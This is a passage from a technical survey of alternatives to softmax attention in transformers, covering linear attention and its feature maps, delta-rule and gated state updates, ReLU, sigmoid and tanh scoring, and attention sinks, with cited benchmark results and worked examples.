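where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all possible $\omega$. This holds because the average of $e^{\omega \cdot x}$ is $e^{\|x\|^2/2}$, and $\|q + k\|^2 = \|q\|^2 + \|k\|^2 + 2\, q \cdot k$. The first factor depends only on the query and the second only on the key. Drawing $m$ random vectors and averaging therefore gives a feature map with $m$ features.

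An older sampling method based on sines and cosines also estimates the exponential correctly on average, but its features can be negative. Its errors are worst for tokens whose weight should be near zero, which are most of the tokens in a typical input. The sum of the estimated weights can also become negative, and dividing by it destabilizes training. The positive features of Choromanski and colleagues are accurate for tokens with near-zero weights.

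Random-feature approximations are inaccurate for the tokens with high scores, which matter most. For independent random vectors, the paper's formula gives a typical relative error of $\sqrt{(e^{\|q+k\|^2} - 1)/m}$, where $m$ is the number of vectors and $\|q + k\|^2$ is at least four times the score. With 256 vectors, the error is at least 46% at a score of 1 and 340% at a score of 2. Reducing it to 10% at a score of 2 would take about 300,000 vectors. Choromanski and colleagues reduce the error by choosing random vectors at right angles to each other, but *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) still concludes that such methods blur sharply peaked attention.

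In *cosFormer*, Qin, Sun and colleagues (2022) asked which properties of softmax a replacement has to keep. They trained the same small language model with several feature maps and fine-tuned it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy was 58.3% with no feature map, 74.3% with a leaky ReLU that lets some negative values through, 77.9% with ReLU and 79.2% with softmax. Avoiding negative weights therefore closed most of the gap between using no feature map and using softmax.

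To close the rest, they multiplied each ReLU weight by a cosine that shrinks with the distance between the tokens:

$$\text{ReLU}(q_i) \cdot \text{ReLU}(k_j)\, \cos\left(\frac{\pi}{2} \cdot \frac{i - j}{M}\right)$$

Here $M$ is at least the length of the input. Because $\cos(a - b) = \cos a \cos b + \sin a \sin b$, this still splits into a query part and a key part, with twice as many features. The cosine gives more weight to nearby tokens regardless of their content, so it can't help a head pick out a relevant token far away. It raised average accuracy only slightly, from 85.1% to 85.3% on five text classification tasks and from 54.2% to 55.2% on a set of long-input tasks.

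On a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, Qin and colleagues report a perplexity of 23.1 for cosFormer, 26.2 for softmax and 30.2 for elu + 1. The comparisons with rival methods need some caution, because Performer's training probably failed in the fine-tuning tests. It scored 50.9% on a task with two possible answers and 35.4% on one with three, which is close to guessing.

Hedgehog (Zhang et al., 2024) learns its feature map. Each head gets a small trainable layer followed by exponentials, and training adjusts this layer until the attention weights resemble those that softmax gives for the same input. The map can learn to produce peaked attention weights without random sampling, although it still has a limited number of features.

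Researchers now focus mainly on how the state should change as new tokens arrive, rather than on choosing a better feature map. The Gated DeltaNet model of Yang and colleagues, for example, passes queries and keys through SiLU, a simple smooth function, rescales them to length one, and leaves out the denominator $z$.

### Why the weights come out flat

Linear attention tends to spread its weight more evenly than softmax for several reasons. The simplest is that its scores grow more slowly as the queries and keys get longer. In the four-token example, making the query five times longer raises the first token's softmax weight to 0.993. Under elu + 1, the mapped query changes from $(2, 2, 2, 2)$ to $(6, 6, 6, 6)$, but this factor of 3 cancels in the division, and the first token keeps its weight of 0.360. Making the keys five times longer instead gives weights of 0.400, 0.300, 0.200 and 0.100.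 However long the keys get, the first token's weight never exceeds 0.4.

This protects somewhat against saturation. In the previous section's example, where a 1 scores 0.1 and a 70 scores 7, a single 70 among 39 ones gets 0.96 of the softmax weight. With a ReLU feature map, the key of the 70 counts 70 times as much as the key of a 1, so its weight is $70/109$, or 0.64. The 70 still gets most of the weight, but the other tokens keep about a third. Models such as Gated DeltaNet rescale every key to length one, so a large input can't gain weight by having a longer key.

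The second reason is that a small number of features limits how many queries can focus on different tokens. If each of $L$ queries needs a different one of $L$ tokens, we can arrange the weights in a matrix with one row per query, ordering the tokens so that the weights on the right tokens lie on the diagonal. Apart from a rescaling of its rows, this matrix is the product of an $L \times C$ matrix and a $C \times L$ matrix, so it has rank at most $C$ and therefore at most $C$ non-zero eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue has absolute value at most one, because the weights in each row are non-negative and sum to one. The diagonal entries add up to the sum of the eigenvalues, which is at most $C$, so the average weight that a query gives the right token is at most $C/L$.

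Under linear attention, a single query can focus sharply on one token. But if 1,000 queries each have a different target among 1,000 tokens, a head with 64 features can give those targets an average weight of at most 0.064, whichever non-negative feature map it uses. The exponential removes this limit because it can turn a low-rank score matrix into a full-rank weight matrix. Masking later tokens can also raise the rank, but the limit still applies when all the queries come after the tokens they are searching.

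The third reason is that different queries can receive the same weights. Han, Pu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Bridging the Divide* that this happens for any continuous feature map with as many features as the query has entries. Multiplying $\varphi(q)$ by a positive number doesn't change the weights, because the number cancels in the division, so only the direction of $\varphi(q)$ matters. A query with $d$ entries has $d$ degrees of freedom, but a direction in $d$ dimensions has only $d - 1$, so some different queries must get the same weights. Softmax gives different queries different weights if the keys are varied enough. The proof does not cover maps with more features than the query has entries, such as cosFormer's.

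Han and colleagues then looked for such collisions in a small image classifier by counting pairs of queries for the same image that had almost identical weights. Such pairs almost never occurred with softmax, but with linear attention many images had more than 32. Flat weights are closer together anyway, so some of these pairs may reflect flatness more than a true collision. They also forced collisions on a softmax model by altering its queries, and accuracy fell from 72.2% to 70.6% or 69.9%, depending on the alteration.

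To prevent collisions, they subtract the average instead of dividing by the total:

$$a_{ij} = \varphi(q_i) \cdot \varphi(k_j) - \frac{1}{L} \sum_l \varphi(q_i) \cdot \varphi(k_l) + \frac{1}{L}$$

Normalising by subtraction instead of division still makes the weights sum to one, but a longer query now gives more uneven weights, and some of them can be negative. In Swin-T, a larger image classifier, switching from division to subtraction raised accuracy from 77.3% to 79.8% with a ReLU feature map. With no feature map, the model failed to train using division but reached 80.2% using subtraction. Softmax scored 81.3%.

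The rest of the gap arose because softmax heads put much more weight on the patches around the query than linear heads did. When Han and colleagues added a small separate term for the nine nearest patches, accuracy rose to 82.4%, above softmax. But these models classify images, where useful information is often nearby, while a language model may need a name from thousands of tokens back.

### Linear attention as the first term of softmax

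Mongaras and Larson (2025), in *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention*, describe exactly what linear attention leaves out. The exponential equals an infinite sum of powers, known as its Taylor series:

$$e^{q \cdot k} = 1 + q \cdot k + \frac{(q \cdot k)^2}{2} + \frac{(q \cdot k)^3}{6} + \dots$$

The $n$th power of a dot product has an exact feature map, made up of all products of $n$ entries of the vector. The exponential is a weighted sum of these powers, so softmax without its denominator is a sum of infinitely many linear attentions, each with its own state. Plain linear attention, with no feature map, keeps only the term $q \cdot k$. The higher terms capture combinations of entries, such as a key that matches the query on two features at once.

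For a head of size 64, the first-order state has 64 features, the second-order state 4,096 and the third-order state 262,144. The tenth-order state has about $10^{18}$, far too many to store.

To find out which parts of softmax matter, Mongaras and Larson trained language models with about 300 million parameters and changed one component at a time. They first replaced the denominator, dividing the sum of exponentially weighted values by its norm instead of by the total weight. This gave almost the same loss as softmax on three collections of text, as well as with 2 billion parameters and with inputs of 4,096 tokens. Dividing by the number of tokens worked about as well but made training unstable, and a learned gate was slightly worse than softmax.

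Replacing the exponential with a ReLU feature map raised the loss far more, whichever denominator they used. They also added the powers back one by one. Starting from the plain dot product, the loss fell smoothly and nearly matched softmax's once they included powers up to the tenth. Starting from ReLU or elu + 1, extra powers lowered the loss but never to softmax's level. They suspect that these maps discard information by restricting the directions in which queries and keys can point.

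The sum up to the tenth power matches the exponential closely only for moderate scores. It gives 99% of the true value at a score of 5, 58% at 10 and 1% at 20. The language models therefore seem to need weights that grow steeply with the score, but not as steeply as the exponential does at very large scores.

The result for the denominator is only a limited departure from softmax. Dividing a vector by its own length changes its size but not its direction, so the tokens keep the same relative weights as under softmax, and one token with a huge score would still far outweigh the others.

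### Forgetting and overwriting

Even with a good feature map, the state is a small memory used for inputs of any length, and plain linear attention only adds to it. To look up a value, the head multiplies the state by a query that resembles the value's key. If all keys are at right angles and have length one, the head gets back exactly the right value. But only $d$ vectors can be at right angles in $d$ dimensions. After that, every lookup also returns parts of other values, which Yang and colleagues call memory collisions. *Limitations and Comparisons of Attention Mechanisms* (Ye, 2026) shows, by counting the possible inputs, that a state needs at least about $n \log n$ bits to return any of $n$ stored values, so no update rule can avoid the problem entirely.

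Gating makes room by forgetting. Before adding a new token, the layer multiplies the whole state by a number $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1, which it computes from that token (the feature maps are left out here to keep the formulas short):

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$$

Mamba2, a recurrent model from 2024, works this way. If $\alpha$ stays at 0.99, a token keeps 37% of its influence after 100 further tokens and 0.004% after 1,000. The model can learn to set $\alpha$ close to 1 when the stored information is still useful and close to 0 when the subject changes, but it can't forget one item and keep the rest. Mongaras and Larson (2026) report in a follow-up thesis that an improved Mamba2 was as accurate as softmax, while its training compute still grew linearly with sequence length.

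The delta rule overwrites instead. The layer first looks up what the state already returns for the new key, and then stores only the difference between that and the new value:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t \left(v_t - S_{t-1} k_t\right) k_t^\top$$

The number $\beta_t$, also between 0 and 1, sets how much of the difference to store. This update is one step of gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, on the squared error of the lookup. In effect, the state is a small model that learns to predict values from keys as it processes the input.

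For example, suppose a head stores the value 10 under the key $(1, 0)$ and then the value 5 under the overlapping key $(0.6, 0.8)$. Plain addition gives the state $(13, 4)$, so looking up the two keys returns 13 and 11 instead of 10 and 5. Under the delta rule with $\beta = 1$, the layer looks up the second key before writing to it and gets 6, so it adds a correction of −1 under that key. The state becomes $(9.4, -0.8)$, and the lookups return 9.4 and 5, which is slightly off for the older value and exact for the newer one.

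We can also write these lookups as attention weights. When the query is the second key, plain addition gives the first token a weight of 0.6, while the delta rule gives it zero. For a query of $(0, 1)$, the delta rule gives the first token a weight of −0.48. The delta rule sharpens attention by subtracting the overlap between keys, without a steep function. But a token's weight now depends on later keys as well as its own score, so the rule is not a scoring function in the usual sense.

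DeltaNet uses the delta rule alone. It can correct individual items, but it has no quick way to clear out old material. Yang and colleagues combined the two ideas in Gated DeltaNet:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top\right) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. The update is the delta rule when $\alpha_t$ is 1, and it wipes the memory when $\alpha_t$ is near 0. Among models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 16.4 for Gated DeltaNet, 16.6 for Mamba2, 17.7 for DeltaNet and 18.5 for a softmax transformer.

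In 2025, the Kimi team introduced Kimi Delta Attention, which replaces the single number $\alpha_t$ with one number per feature of the key, so the layer can forget some features quickly and retain others. Gated DeltaNet-2, from 2026, also replaces $\beta_t$ with two sets of numbers, one for erasing old content and one for writing new content.

### A comparison of the newer designs

Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Attention Architectures*, trained all four designs and softmax under similar conditions. Each model had roughly 310 to 350 million parameters and was trained on 15 billion tokens of educational web text, in sequences of 4,096 tokens. They also tested hybrids, in which every third layer uses softmax. The table gives the results with Muon, a recent training algorithm that lowered the loss of every design. Lower loss is better, and speed is relative to the fastest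 run in the study.

| Design | Loss, all layers of this type | Training speed | Loss, hybrid with softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 2.349 | 79.7% | – |
| DeltaNet | 2.334 | 89.2% | 2.299 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 2.397 | 95.0% | 2.321 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 2.290 | 68.5% | 2.273 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 2.415 | 80.7% | 2.345 |

Kimi Delta Attention did best, even without any softmax layers. Its loss of 2.290 corresponds to a perplexity about 6% lower than softmax's. It was also the slowest design at this length.

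The other results don't improve with each successive refinement. Gated DeltaNet did worse than the simpler DeltaNet, the opposite of what Yang and colleagues found with larger models. Gated DeltaNet-2 did worst, although it can reproduce Kimi Delta Attention exactly with suitable gate settings. Cerruti and colleagues ran each configuration only once and did not tune all designs equally, so the ranking could easily change. The safer conclusion is that linear designs can now match softmax on average loss at this scale.

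The speed advantage becomes clear on longer inputs. At 32,000 tokens, one training step took 3.37 seconds with softmax, 1.56 seconds with a Gated DeltaNet hybrid and 0.96 seconds with Gated DeltaNet alone. Going from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens made the softmax step 2.9 times longer and the pure Gated DeltaNet step only 1.1 times longer.

A model can have a low average loss and still be poor at focusing on a particular earlier token, because most words in a text are predictable without looking one up. In tests by Yang and colleagues, Gated DeltaNet had a lower perplexity than the softmax transformer but averaged 30.6% on tasks that require finding facts in real documents, compared with 37.0% for the transformer.

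## ReLU and sigmoid scoring: weighting each token on its own

Unlike linear attention, ReLU and sigmoid scoring still compute a score for every pair of tokens, so they take about as much compute as softmax. Because each token's weight depends only on its own score, a token with a huge score can't push the other tokens' weights to zero, but the size of a head's output can change with the length of the input. Early versions trained badly because of this change in size, and later ones differ mainly in how they control it.

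### Why plain ReLU fails to train

ReLU scoring sets negative scores to zero and uses positive scores directly as weights:

$$a_{ij} = \max(0, s_{ij})$$

ReLU's derivative is 1 for any positive score, so the weight never saturates. For a negative score, the weight and the derivative are both 0, so the token adds nothing to the head's output and the head gets no training signal about whether the score should have been higher.

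Shen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on ReLU and Softmax in Transformer*, calculated how the output grows with length. If the scores and values are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the average square of a score is 1. ReLU sets the negative half of the scores to zero, so the average square of a weight is ½. Multiplying each weight by an independent value gives a term with variance ½, and the sum over $L$ tokens has variance $L/2$. The typical size of an output is therefore about 4 for a sentence of 32 tokens and 32 for a document of 2,048. Softmax outputs always stay within the range of the values.

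Zhang, Titov and Sennrich (2021), in *Sparse Attention with Linear Units*, had already run into this problem. When they replaced softmax with ReLU in an English-to-German translation model, the training loss did not fall. They then divided the joined outputs of each layer's heads by their root mean square, which fixes their overall size. The model now trained, but it scored only 26.0 BLEU, compared with 26.9 for softmax. BLEU measures overlap with human translations, and higher is better. Adding a gate, which multiplies each entry of the output by a number between 0 and 1, raised the score to 26.6. On four other language pairs, the gated version scored between 0.3 points below softmax and 0.7 above it.

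The lower score came from using ReLU in the layers that process the English source sentence. With ReLU only in those layers, the score fell to 26.3. With ReLU only in the layers that read the German text written so far, or only in those that look back at the source, it was 27.0, slightly above softmax. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the layers processing the source need to combine information from many tokens, and that exact zeros prevent this.

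Shen and colleagues divided the weights by $\gamma\sqrt{L/2}$ instead, where $\gamma$ is a constant, to cancel the growth they had calculated. On a small German-to-English dataset this gave 33.2 BLEU, against 34.2 for softmax. They found that 94% of the weights were zero, so most heads were attending to too few tokens. To correct this, they added two penalties to the training loss. The first pushes the sum of the weights towards 1, and the second stops the weights from becoming too even. The entropy of the weights, which measures how evenly they spread, rose from 0.08 to 1.60, roughly the difference between attending to one token and attending equally to five. The model then scored 34.6, slightly better than softmax. The improved method partly returns to normalisation, since the first penalty encourages the weights to sum to 1 without forcing them to.

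The same model beat softmax by 0.03 points when documents had at most 128 tokens, by 1.15 points at 1,024 and by 0.69 at 2,048. Shen and colleagues attribute its advantage on longer documents to softmax concentrating on too few tokens. The training and test documents had the same length limit, so the experiment doesn't measure length generalisation.

### Dividing by the input length

Wortsman and colleagues found a simpler remedy for vision transformers. They trained models from small to large on ImageNet-21k, a collection of about 14 million labelled pictures, and computed the weights as

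$$a_{ij} = \frac{h(s_{ij})}{L^{\alpha}}$$

They tried seven functions for $h$, including ReLU, its square, sigmoid and the unchanged score. They also varied the exponent $\alpha$, where 0 means no division and 1 means division by $L$. The best results usually came with $\alpha$ close to 1. No function was clearly best at that setting, so they chose ReLU for its speed. ReLU divided by $L$ approached or matched softmax with the same training compute.

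Wortsman and colleagues did not know why dividing by $L$ helps. It probably helped by making the outputs small when training starts. It can't have helped by adjusting to inputs of different lengths, because a vision transformer normally cuts every picture into the same number of patches, so $L$ is constant during training.

When lengths vary, whether to divide by $\sqrt{L}$ or $L$ depends on the values. Shen and colleagues assume that the values are independent and have mean zero, in which case the values largely cancel when added up. If all the values share a component, it doesn't cancel. With random scores, its total weight is about $0.4L$, so it still grows with length after dividing by $\sqrt{L}$ but stays constant after dividing by $L$.

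Zhang and colleagues' root-mean-square rescaling makes either division unnecessary. If all the outputs shrink by the same factor, their root mean square shrinks by that factor too, so the factor cancels.

### Sorting instead of comparing every pair

ReLU attention normally takes as much computation as softmax, because the head still needs every score. Vialard and Boufadène (2026), in *Sliced ReLU attention*, avoid this by reducing each query to a single number $p_i$ and each key to a single number $r_j$. The weights are

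$$a_{ij} = \frac{\max(0,\ p_i - r_j)}{\sum_l |p_i - r_l|}$$

Only keys with $r_j$ below $p_i$ contribute to the output. Leaving out the denominator, their weighted sum is

$$\sum_{r_j < p_i} (p_i - r_j)\, v_j = p_i \sum_{r_j < p_i} v_j - \sum_{r_j < p_i} r_j v_j$$

If the layer sorts the keys and queries together, it can compute both sums on the right as running totals in one pass through the list. Sorting takes about $L \log L$ steps, so the computation grows only slightly faster than the length. On texts of about 4,000 tokens, the trained model processed four times as many texts per second as a softmax model.

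In exchange for this saving, different queries within a head can't pick out different tokens, because the key with the lowest $r_j$ gets the highest weight from every query. A second version, ReLU-bump, uses $\max(0, 1 - |p_i - r_j|/b)/L$ instead, where $b$ sets the width of the bump. Each query gives the most weight to the keys whose $r_j$ is closest to its $p_i$.

On Long Range Arena, a set of five long-input tasks, the first version averaged 62.9% and softmax 59.8%. Its lead came from Pathfinder, where the model must judge whether a line connects two points in an image (89.9% against 72.2%). On the other four tasks it averaged 56.2%, slightly below softmax's 56.7%. On ModelNet40, a test of recognising 3D objects, the first version reached 76.2%, ReLU-bump 85.4% and softmax 86.3%. ReLU-bump fell further behind softmax on language. After the same pretraining on 160 gigabytes of English text,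 it scored 74.3% at judging whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 86.3% for softmax.

### Sigmoid scoring and its bias

Sigmoid scoring turns each score independently into a weight between 0 and 1. Before the transformer, *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (Martins and Astudillo, 2016) compared several kinds of attention in a recurrent network that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Sigmoid weights did worse than softmax.

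The version that Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024), in *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, developed at Apple adds a bias $b$ to every score:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_{ij} + b)}}, \qquad b = -\ln L$$

Without the bias, a score of 0 gives a weight of ½. Scores are close to 0 when training starts, so the weights for an input of 4,096 tokens would add up to about 2,048, and the output would be about 2,048 times the average value. Under softmax, the output would be about equal to the average value. Ramapuram and colleagues identify these large early outputs as the main reason sigmoid attention had trained badly.

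Putting $b = -\ln L$ into the formula gives

$$a_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + L e^{-s_{ij}}} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{ij}} + L}$$

A score of 0 now gives a weight of $1/(L+1)$, so the total starts near one. When a score is well below $\ln L$, the weight is close to $e^{s_{ij}}/L$. Softmax also uses an exponential, but divides it by the sum of exponentials instead of the number of tokens. The weight begins to level off at 1 only when the score is above $\ln L$, which is 6.9 for 1,000 tokens.

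In Mongaras and Larson's experiments, dividing exponentials by the number of tokens gave about the same loss as softmax but made training unstable. Sigmoid scoring is similar but caps each weight, which stops a single large score from producing an enormous output.

Ramapuram and colleagues suggest that the bias and Wortsman's division by $L$ both work because they let the output approach a finite limit as the input grows. But in a speech recognition model with a learned bias, also dividing by $L$ raised the share of wrong words from 2.2% to 2.7% on clear recordings and from 5.2% to 6.6% on harder ones.

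### What sigmoid models need to match softmax

Like the bias, a position penalty that grows with distance keeps the early outputs small. It lowers the scores of distant tokens, which brings their sigmoid weights close to zero. A third option is to normalise the attention layer's output before adding it to the token's old vector.

Larger language models needed more than one of these measures. Ramapuram and colleagues trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, all with the distance penalty, and averaged each model's accuracy over nine English tests.

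| Model | Training length | Softmax | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 2,048 tokens | 49.4% | 49.5% |
| 1 billion parameters | 4,096 tokens | 49.2% | 48.2% |
| 1 billion parameters, normalised attention output | 4,096 tokens | 49.4% | 50.2% |
| 7 billion parameters, normalised attention output | 4,096 tokens | 59.0% | 59.6% |

Slight instabilities in training caused the loss at 4,096 tokens, and normalising the attention output removed it. Sigmoid is also modestly faster, because the software doesn't need to track the total and maximum for each query. Training steps for the largest model were 1.13 times faster.

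In image classification, sigmoid needed no bias to match softmax, but removing LayerScale, a learned factor that multiplies each layer's contribution, lowered its accuracy by about one point. Sigmoid also matched softmax in three methods for learning from unlabelled images, although one of them needed the bias.

Sigmoid and ReLU models were harder to train for speech recognition. Sigmoid models needed QK norm or a suitable learned bias to prevent sudden jumps in the training loss, and ReLU was unstable and less accurate. With QK norm, LayerScale and rotary position encoding, sigmoid got 2.3% of words wrong on clear recordings and 5.4% on harder ones, compared with 2.2% and 5.5% for softmax.

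In *Sigmoid Attention as a Better Substrate for Learned KV Cache Eviction*, a smaller comparison, Li trained models about the size of GPT-2 and found sigmoid worse than softmax at ordinary language modelling. Sigmoid had an advantage when the models learned to delete stored keys and values to save memory, as the deletions barely changed the perplexity of sigmoid models. This fits the formula, since deleting a token raises every remaining weight under softmax but doesn't affect the other weights under sigmoid if the bias stays the same.

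### Saturation and focus without competition

In the earlier prompt with a single 70 among 39 ones, the 70 scores 7 and each 1 scores 0.1. The 70 gets 96% of the total weight under softmax, 64% under ReLU, and 48% under sigmoid with $b = -\ln 40$. If the outlier is 700, its score rises to 70. Its share is then nearly 100% under softmax and 95% under ReLU, but only 49% under sigmoid, because its sigmoid weight was already close to the maximum of 1. Under both ReLU and sigmoid, the larger outlier doesn't change the weights or derivatives of the ones. But the outlier's ReLU weight increases tenfold, so the output can still grow far beyond anything the model saw in training.

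It is harder to focus attention on one token when tokens don't compete for weight. Suppose one relevant token among 1,000 scores 10 and the other 999 share a lower score. This table gives the relevant token's share of the total weight.

| Score of the other tokens | Softmax | Sigmoid, bias −ln 1,000 | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 99.97% | 99.3% | 100% |
| 0 | 95.7% | 48.9% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 93.0% | 36.8% | 2.0% |

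When the other tokens score 0, the relevant token's sigmoid weight is 0.957, almost the same as under softmax. But the other tokens' weights add up to 0.998 under sigmoid and only 0.043 under softmax. A sigmoid head can reduce this total by giving irrelevant tokens negative scores, so it has to learn the right level for the scores as well as the right differences between them, whereas softmax weights depend only on the differences.

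The harm the background does to the output depends on the irrelevant tokens' values. If they are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, a sum of 999 of them with weights of about 0.001 is typically only 0.03 in size. If they share a component, the output contains that component at almost full strength. A later layer might learn to subtract it if it is nearly the same in every input.

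ReLU can exclude irrelevant tokens completely, but only if their scores are zero or less. Under ReLU, 999 tokens with a score of 0.5, which would be harmless under softmax, together outweigh the relevant one 50 to 1. Dividing by length also reduces the relevant token's weight to $10/1{,}000$, or 0.01, so the head passes on just 1% of that token's value. The output points in the right direction but may be too small to matter when added to the token's old vector. A weight of 0.957 would require a score of 957. Larger values or a normalised output can make up for the small output.

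Some evidence suggests that ReLU heads pick out relevant tokens in practice. Zhang and colleagues compared the attention weights of their English-to-German models with human judgements of which words correspond. The error rate of the best head in each layer averaged 52.4% for ReLU and 54.3% for softmax.

Attention still disperses under both functions when their weights depend on length in this way. If the input grows to a million tokens and the scores stay at 10 and 0, the relevant token's weight falls to 0.022 under both softmax and sigmoid, and to 0.00001 under ReLU. Keeping the sigmoid bias at −ln 1,000 holds the relevant token's weight at 0.957, but the other weights then add up to 999. The irrelevant tokens would have to score about −9.9, almost 20 points below the relevant one, to bring that total below 0.05.

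ReLU without division by $L$ avoids this in principle, because adding irrelevant tokens doesn't change the output if their scores are all negative. Dividing by $L$ keeps training stable but removes this advantage, and trained sigmoid and ReLU models can lose accuracy on inputs longer than those in training.

### Attention sinks

Pointwise scoring also lets a head add little or nothing to a token's old vector, which is best when the head has nothing useful to contribute. A softmax head's weights must sum to one, but the head can get a similar result by giving nearly all the weight to a token whose value vector is close to zero.

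An attention sink is a token that receives a very large share of attention although it carries little information. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of attention sinks. In Meta's LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token often gets the highest weight in 98% of heads. It is a convenient sink because every later token can attend to it. Punctuation marks can also become sinks, as can background patches in images.

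Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that softmax attention must form sinks to solve some tasks. In the paper's task, each input starts with a marker that has no content. The other tokens contain random numbers, and one at a random position is a trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the start marker. Everywhere else it must output zero. Trained models have heads that behave similarly, such as one in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token.

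The proof works by contradiction. Suppose an accurate single-layer softmax model gives an ordinary token substantial weight at a position where the output should be zero. The values of different tokens can't reliably cancel, because the model must also be right on shorter inputs that contain fewer of them, so the ordinary token's value must be almost zero. But then the model can't recover that token's content to compute the average at the trigger. So as the error approaches zero, the weight on the start marker must approach one at every position except the trigger. In a model with several layers, the proof guarantees a sink in at least one layer and at one position.

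ReLU solves the task exactly without a sink. Ran-Milo constructs a head whose scores are a positive constant when the query comes from the trigger and zero otherwise. At the trigger, every token after the start marker gets the same weight, and dividing by the number of these tokens gives the average. At all other positions, every weight is zero.

To test the predictions, Ran-Milo trained models on inputs of 16 tokens. On 1,000 test inputs with the trigger in position 8, the single-layer softmax model put almost all its weight on the start marker at every position except 8. The ReLU model reached similar accuracy with almost no weight on the start marker. The same contrast appeared in models with two layers of two heads each and in models with four layers of four heads each, although some heads in the larger softmax model had no sink.

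The proof extends to any scoring function that keeps the total weight above a fixed positive amount and never raises existing weights when another token is added to the input. So if the weights still sum to one, replacing the exponential with a slower-growing positive function doesn't remove the need for a sink. Sigmoid doesn't meet the first condition, because with the bias $-\ln L$ and a score of −5 for every token, its total weight is just 0.007.

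Heads in the ReLU translation models of Zhang and colleagues also learned to switch off, giving zero weight to every source token. One head was off for 95% of the words it processed but regularly became active after a comma. Another was off for 83% of words and tended to respond after verbs. Heads switched off more often when the researchers shuffled the translations so they no longer matched their sources. The researchers also ranked the training sentence pairs by how often heads switched off, and sampled 100 pairs from each end of the ranking. About 95% of the translations were good in the sample where heads rarely switched off, compared with about 1% in the sample where they often did.

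*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* distinguishes two kinds of sink in image models. The first kind lets a head do nothing. The sink's value is less than a fifth of the usual size, and setting it to zero barely changes the model's final representations. In the second kind, the value has a normal size, and the head adds nearly the same vector to every token, which can spread information about the whole image. Adding gates that let heads suppress their output eliminated the first kind but increased the second. ReLU scoring removes the need for the first kind, but a model might still use one token to pass information to all the others.

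### ReLU as a filter before softmax

The Chinese company DeepSeek uses ReLU scores to choose tokens for softmax attention. Its V3.2 model introduced an indexer, a small component that takes little compute and scores earlier tokens so that the main attention layer processes only the best matches. V4, released on April 24, 2026 (DeepSeek, 2026), still uses this design. According to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*, some of V4's layers first compress the stored keys and values by a factor of four. The indexer then computes dot products in several heads, applies ReLU, and selects a fixed number of the highest-scoring compressed blocks for each query.

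The weaknesses of ReLU matter less in this role because the indexer only has to rank the blocks. Its total score can grow with the input without affecting the size of any output. ReLU also prevents a negative score from one head from offsetting a strong match in another. If a block gets dot products of 5 and −4 from two equally weighted heads, their plain sum is 1, but their sum after ReLU is 5. Softmax then distributes its weight over the same number of blocks at any input length, which limits dispersion as long as the indexer ranks the relevant block high enough to include it.

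## Tanh and other scoring that allows negative weights

Softmax, ReLU and sigmoid never produce negative weights, so a head can ignore a token but can't subtract it. Tanh scoring allows subtraction by giving each token a weight between −1 and 1. Attention layers can also use tanh but still compute the weights with softmax, which is easy to mistake for tanh scoring.

### Where tanh appears in attention

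Additive attention, which Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio introduced for translation in 2014, applies softmax to scores computed with tanh:

$$s_{ij} = u \cdot \tanh(W q_i + U k_j)$$

The network learns the vector $u$ and the matrices $W$ and $U$. Tanh acts on each entry separately. *CogAlign* (2021), which uses text to weight signals recorded from human readers, also applies softmax after tanh.

Google's Gemma 2 language models, released in 2024, use tanh to cap the scores before softmax, replacing $s$ with $50 \tanh(s/50)$. A score of 10 barely changes, to 9.9, while a score of 100 becomes 48.2. Softmax can still saturate with this cap, because a token that scores 48.2 gets practically all the weight when the other tokens score 0.

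Tanh replaces softmax only when its output is the weight itself:

$$a_{ij} = \tanh(s_{ij})$$

### What tanh scoring does

Tanh is a stretched and shifted sigmoid. Writing $\sigma(x)$ for the sigmoid function,

$$2\sigma(2x) - 1 = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-2x}} - 1 = \frac{1 - e^{-2x}}{1 + e^{-2x}} = \tanh(x)$$

The output of a tanh head is therefore

$$\sum_j \tanh(s_{ij})\, v_j = 2\sum_j \sigma(2 s_{ij})\, v_j - \sum_j v_j$$

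A tanh head equals a sigmoid head with doubled scores and doubled weights, minus the unweighted sum of all the values. When scores are near 0, tanh weights add up to about 0, so tanh scoring avoids the large outputs early in training that sigmoid scoring needs a bias to prevent. The output still grows with the number of tokens because the weighted sum is not normalised. If scores and values are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the output's typical size is about 40 for 4,096 tokens.

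Tanh limits how large any token's weight can get. In the earlier prompt with one 70 among 39 ones, the 70 gets 20% of the total tanh weight, less than half its share under sigmoid. Replacing the 70 with a 700 doesn't change that share. However, the 700's value vector is ten times longer than the 70's, so it contributes ten times as much to the output unless the model rescales its token vectors first.

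Tanh also saturates. Its derivative is $1 - \tanh^2(s)$, which falls from 1 at a score of 0 to 0.42 at 1, 0.07 at 2 and 0.0002 at 5. A saturated token doesn't affect the derivatives of the others, so training can still change the scores of the ones in the example. But the head can hardly rank its strongest matches. Tokens that score 5 and 10 both get a weight of about 1, whereas softmax would give the second 148 times the weight of the first.

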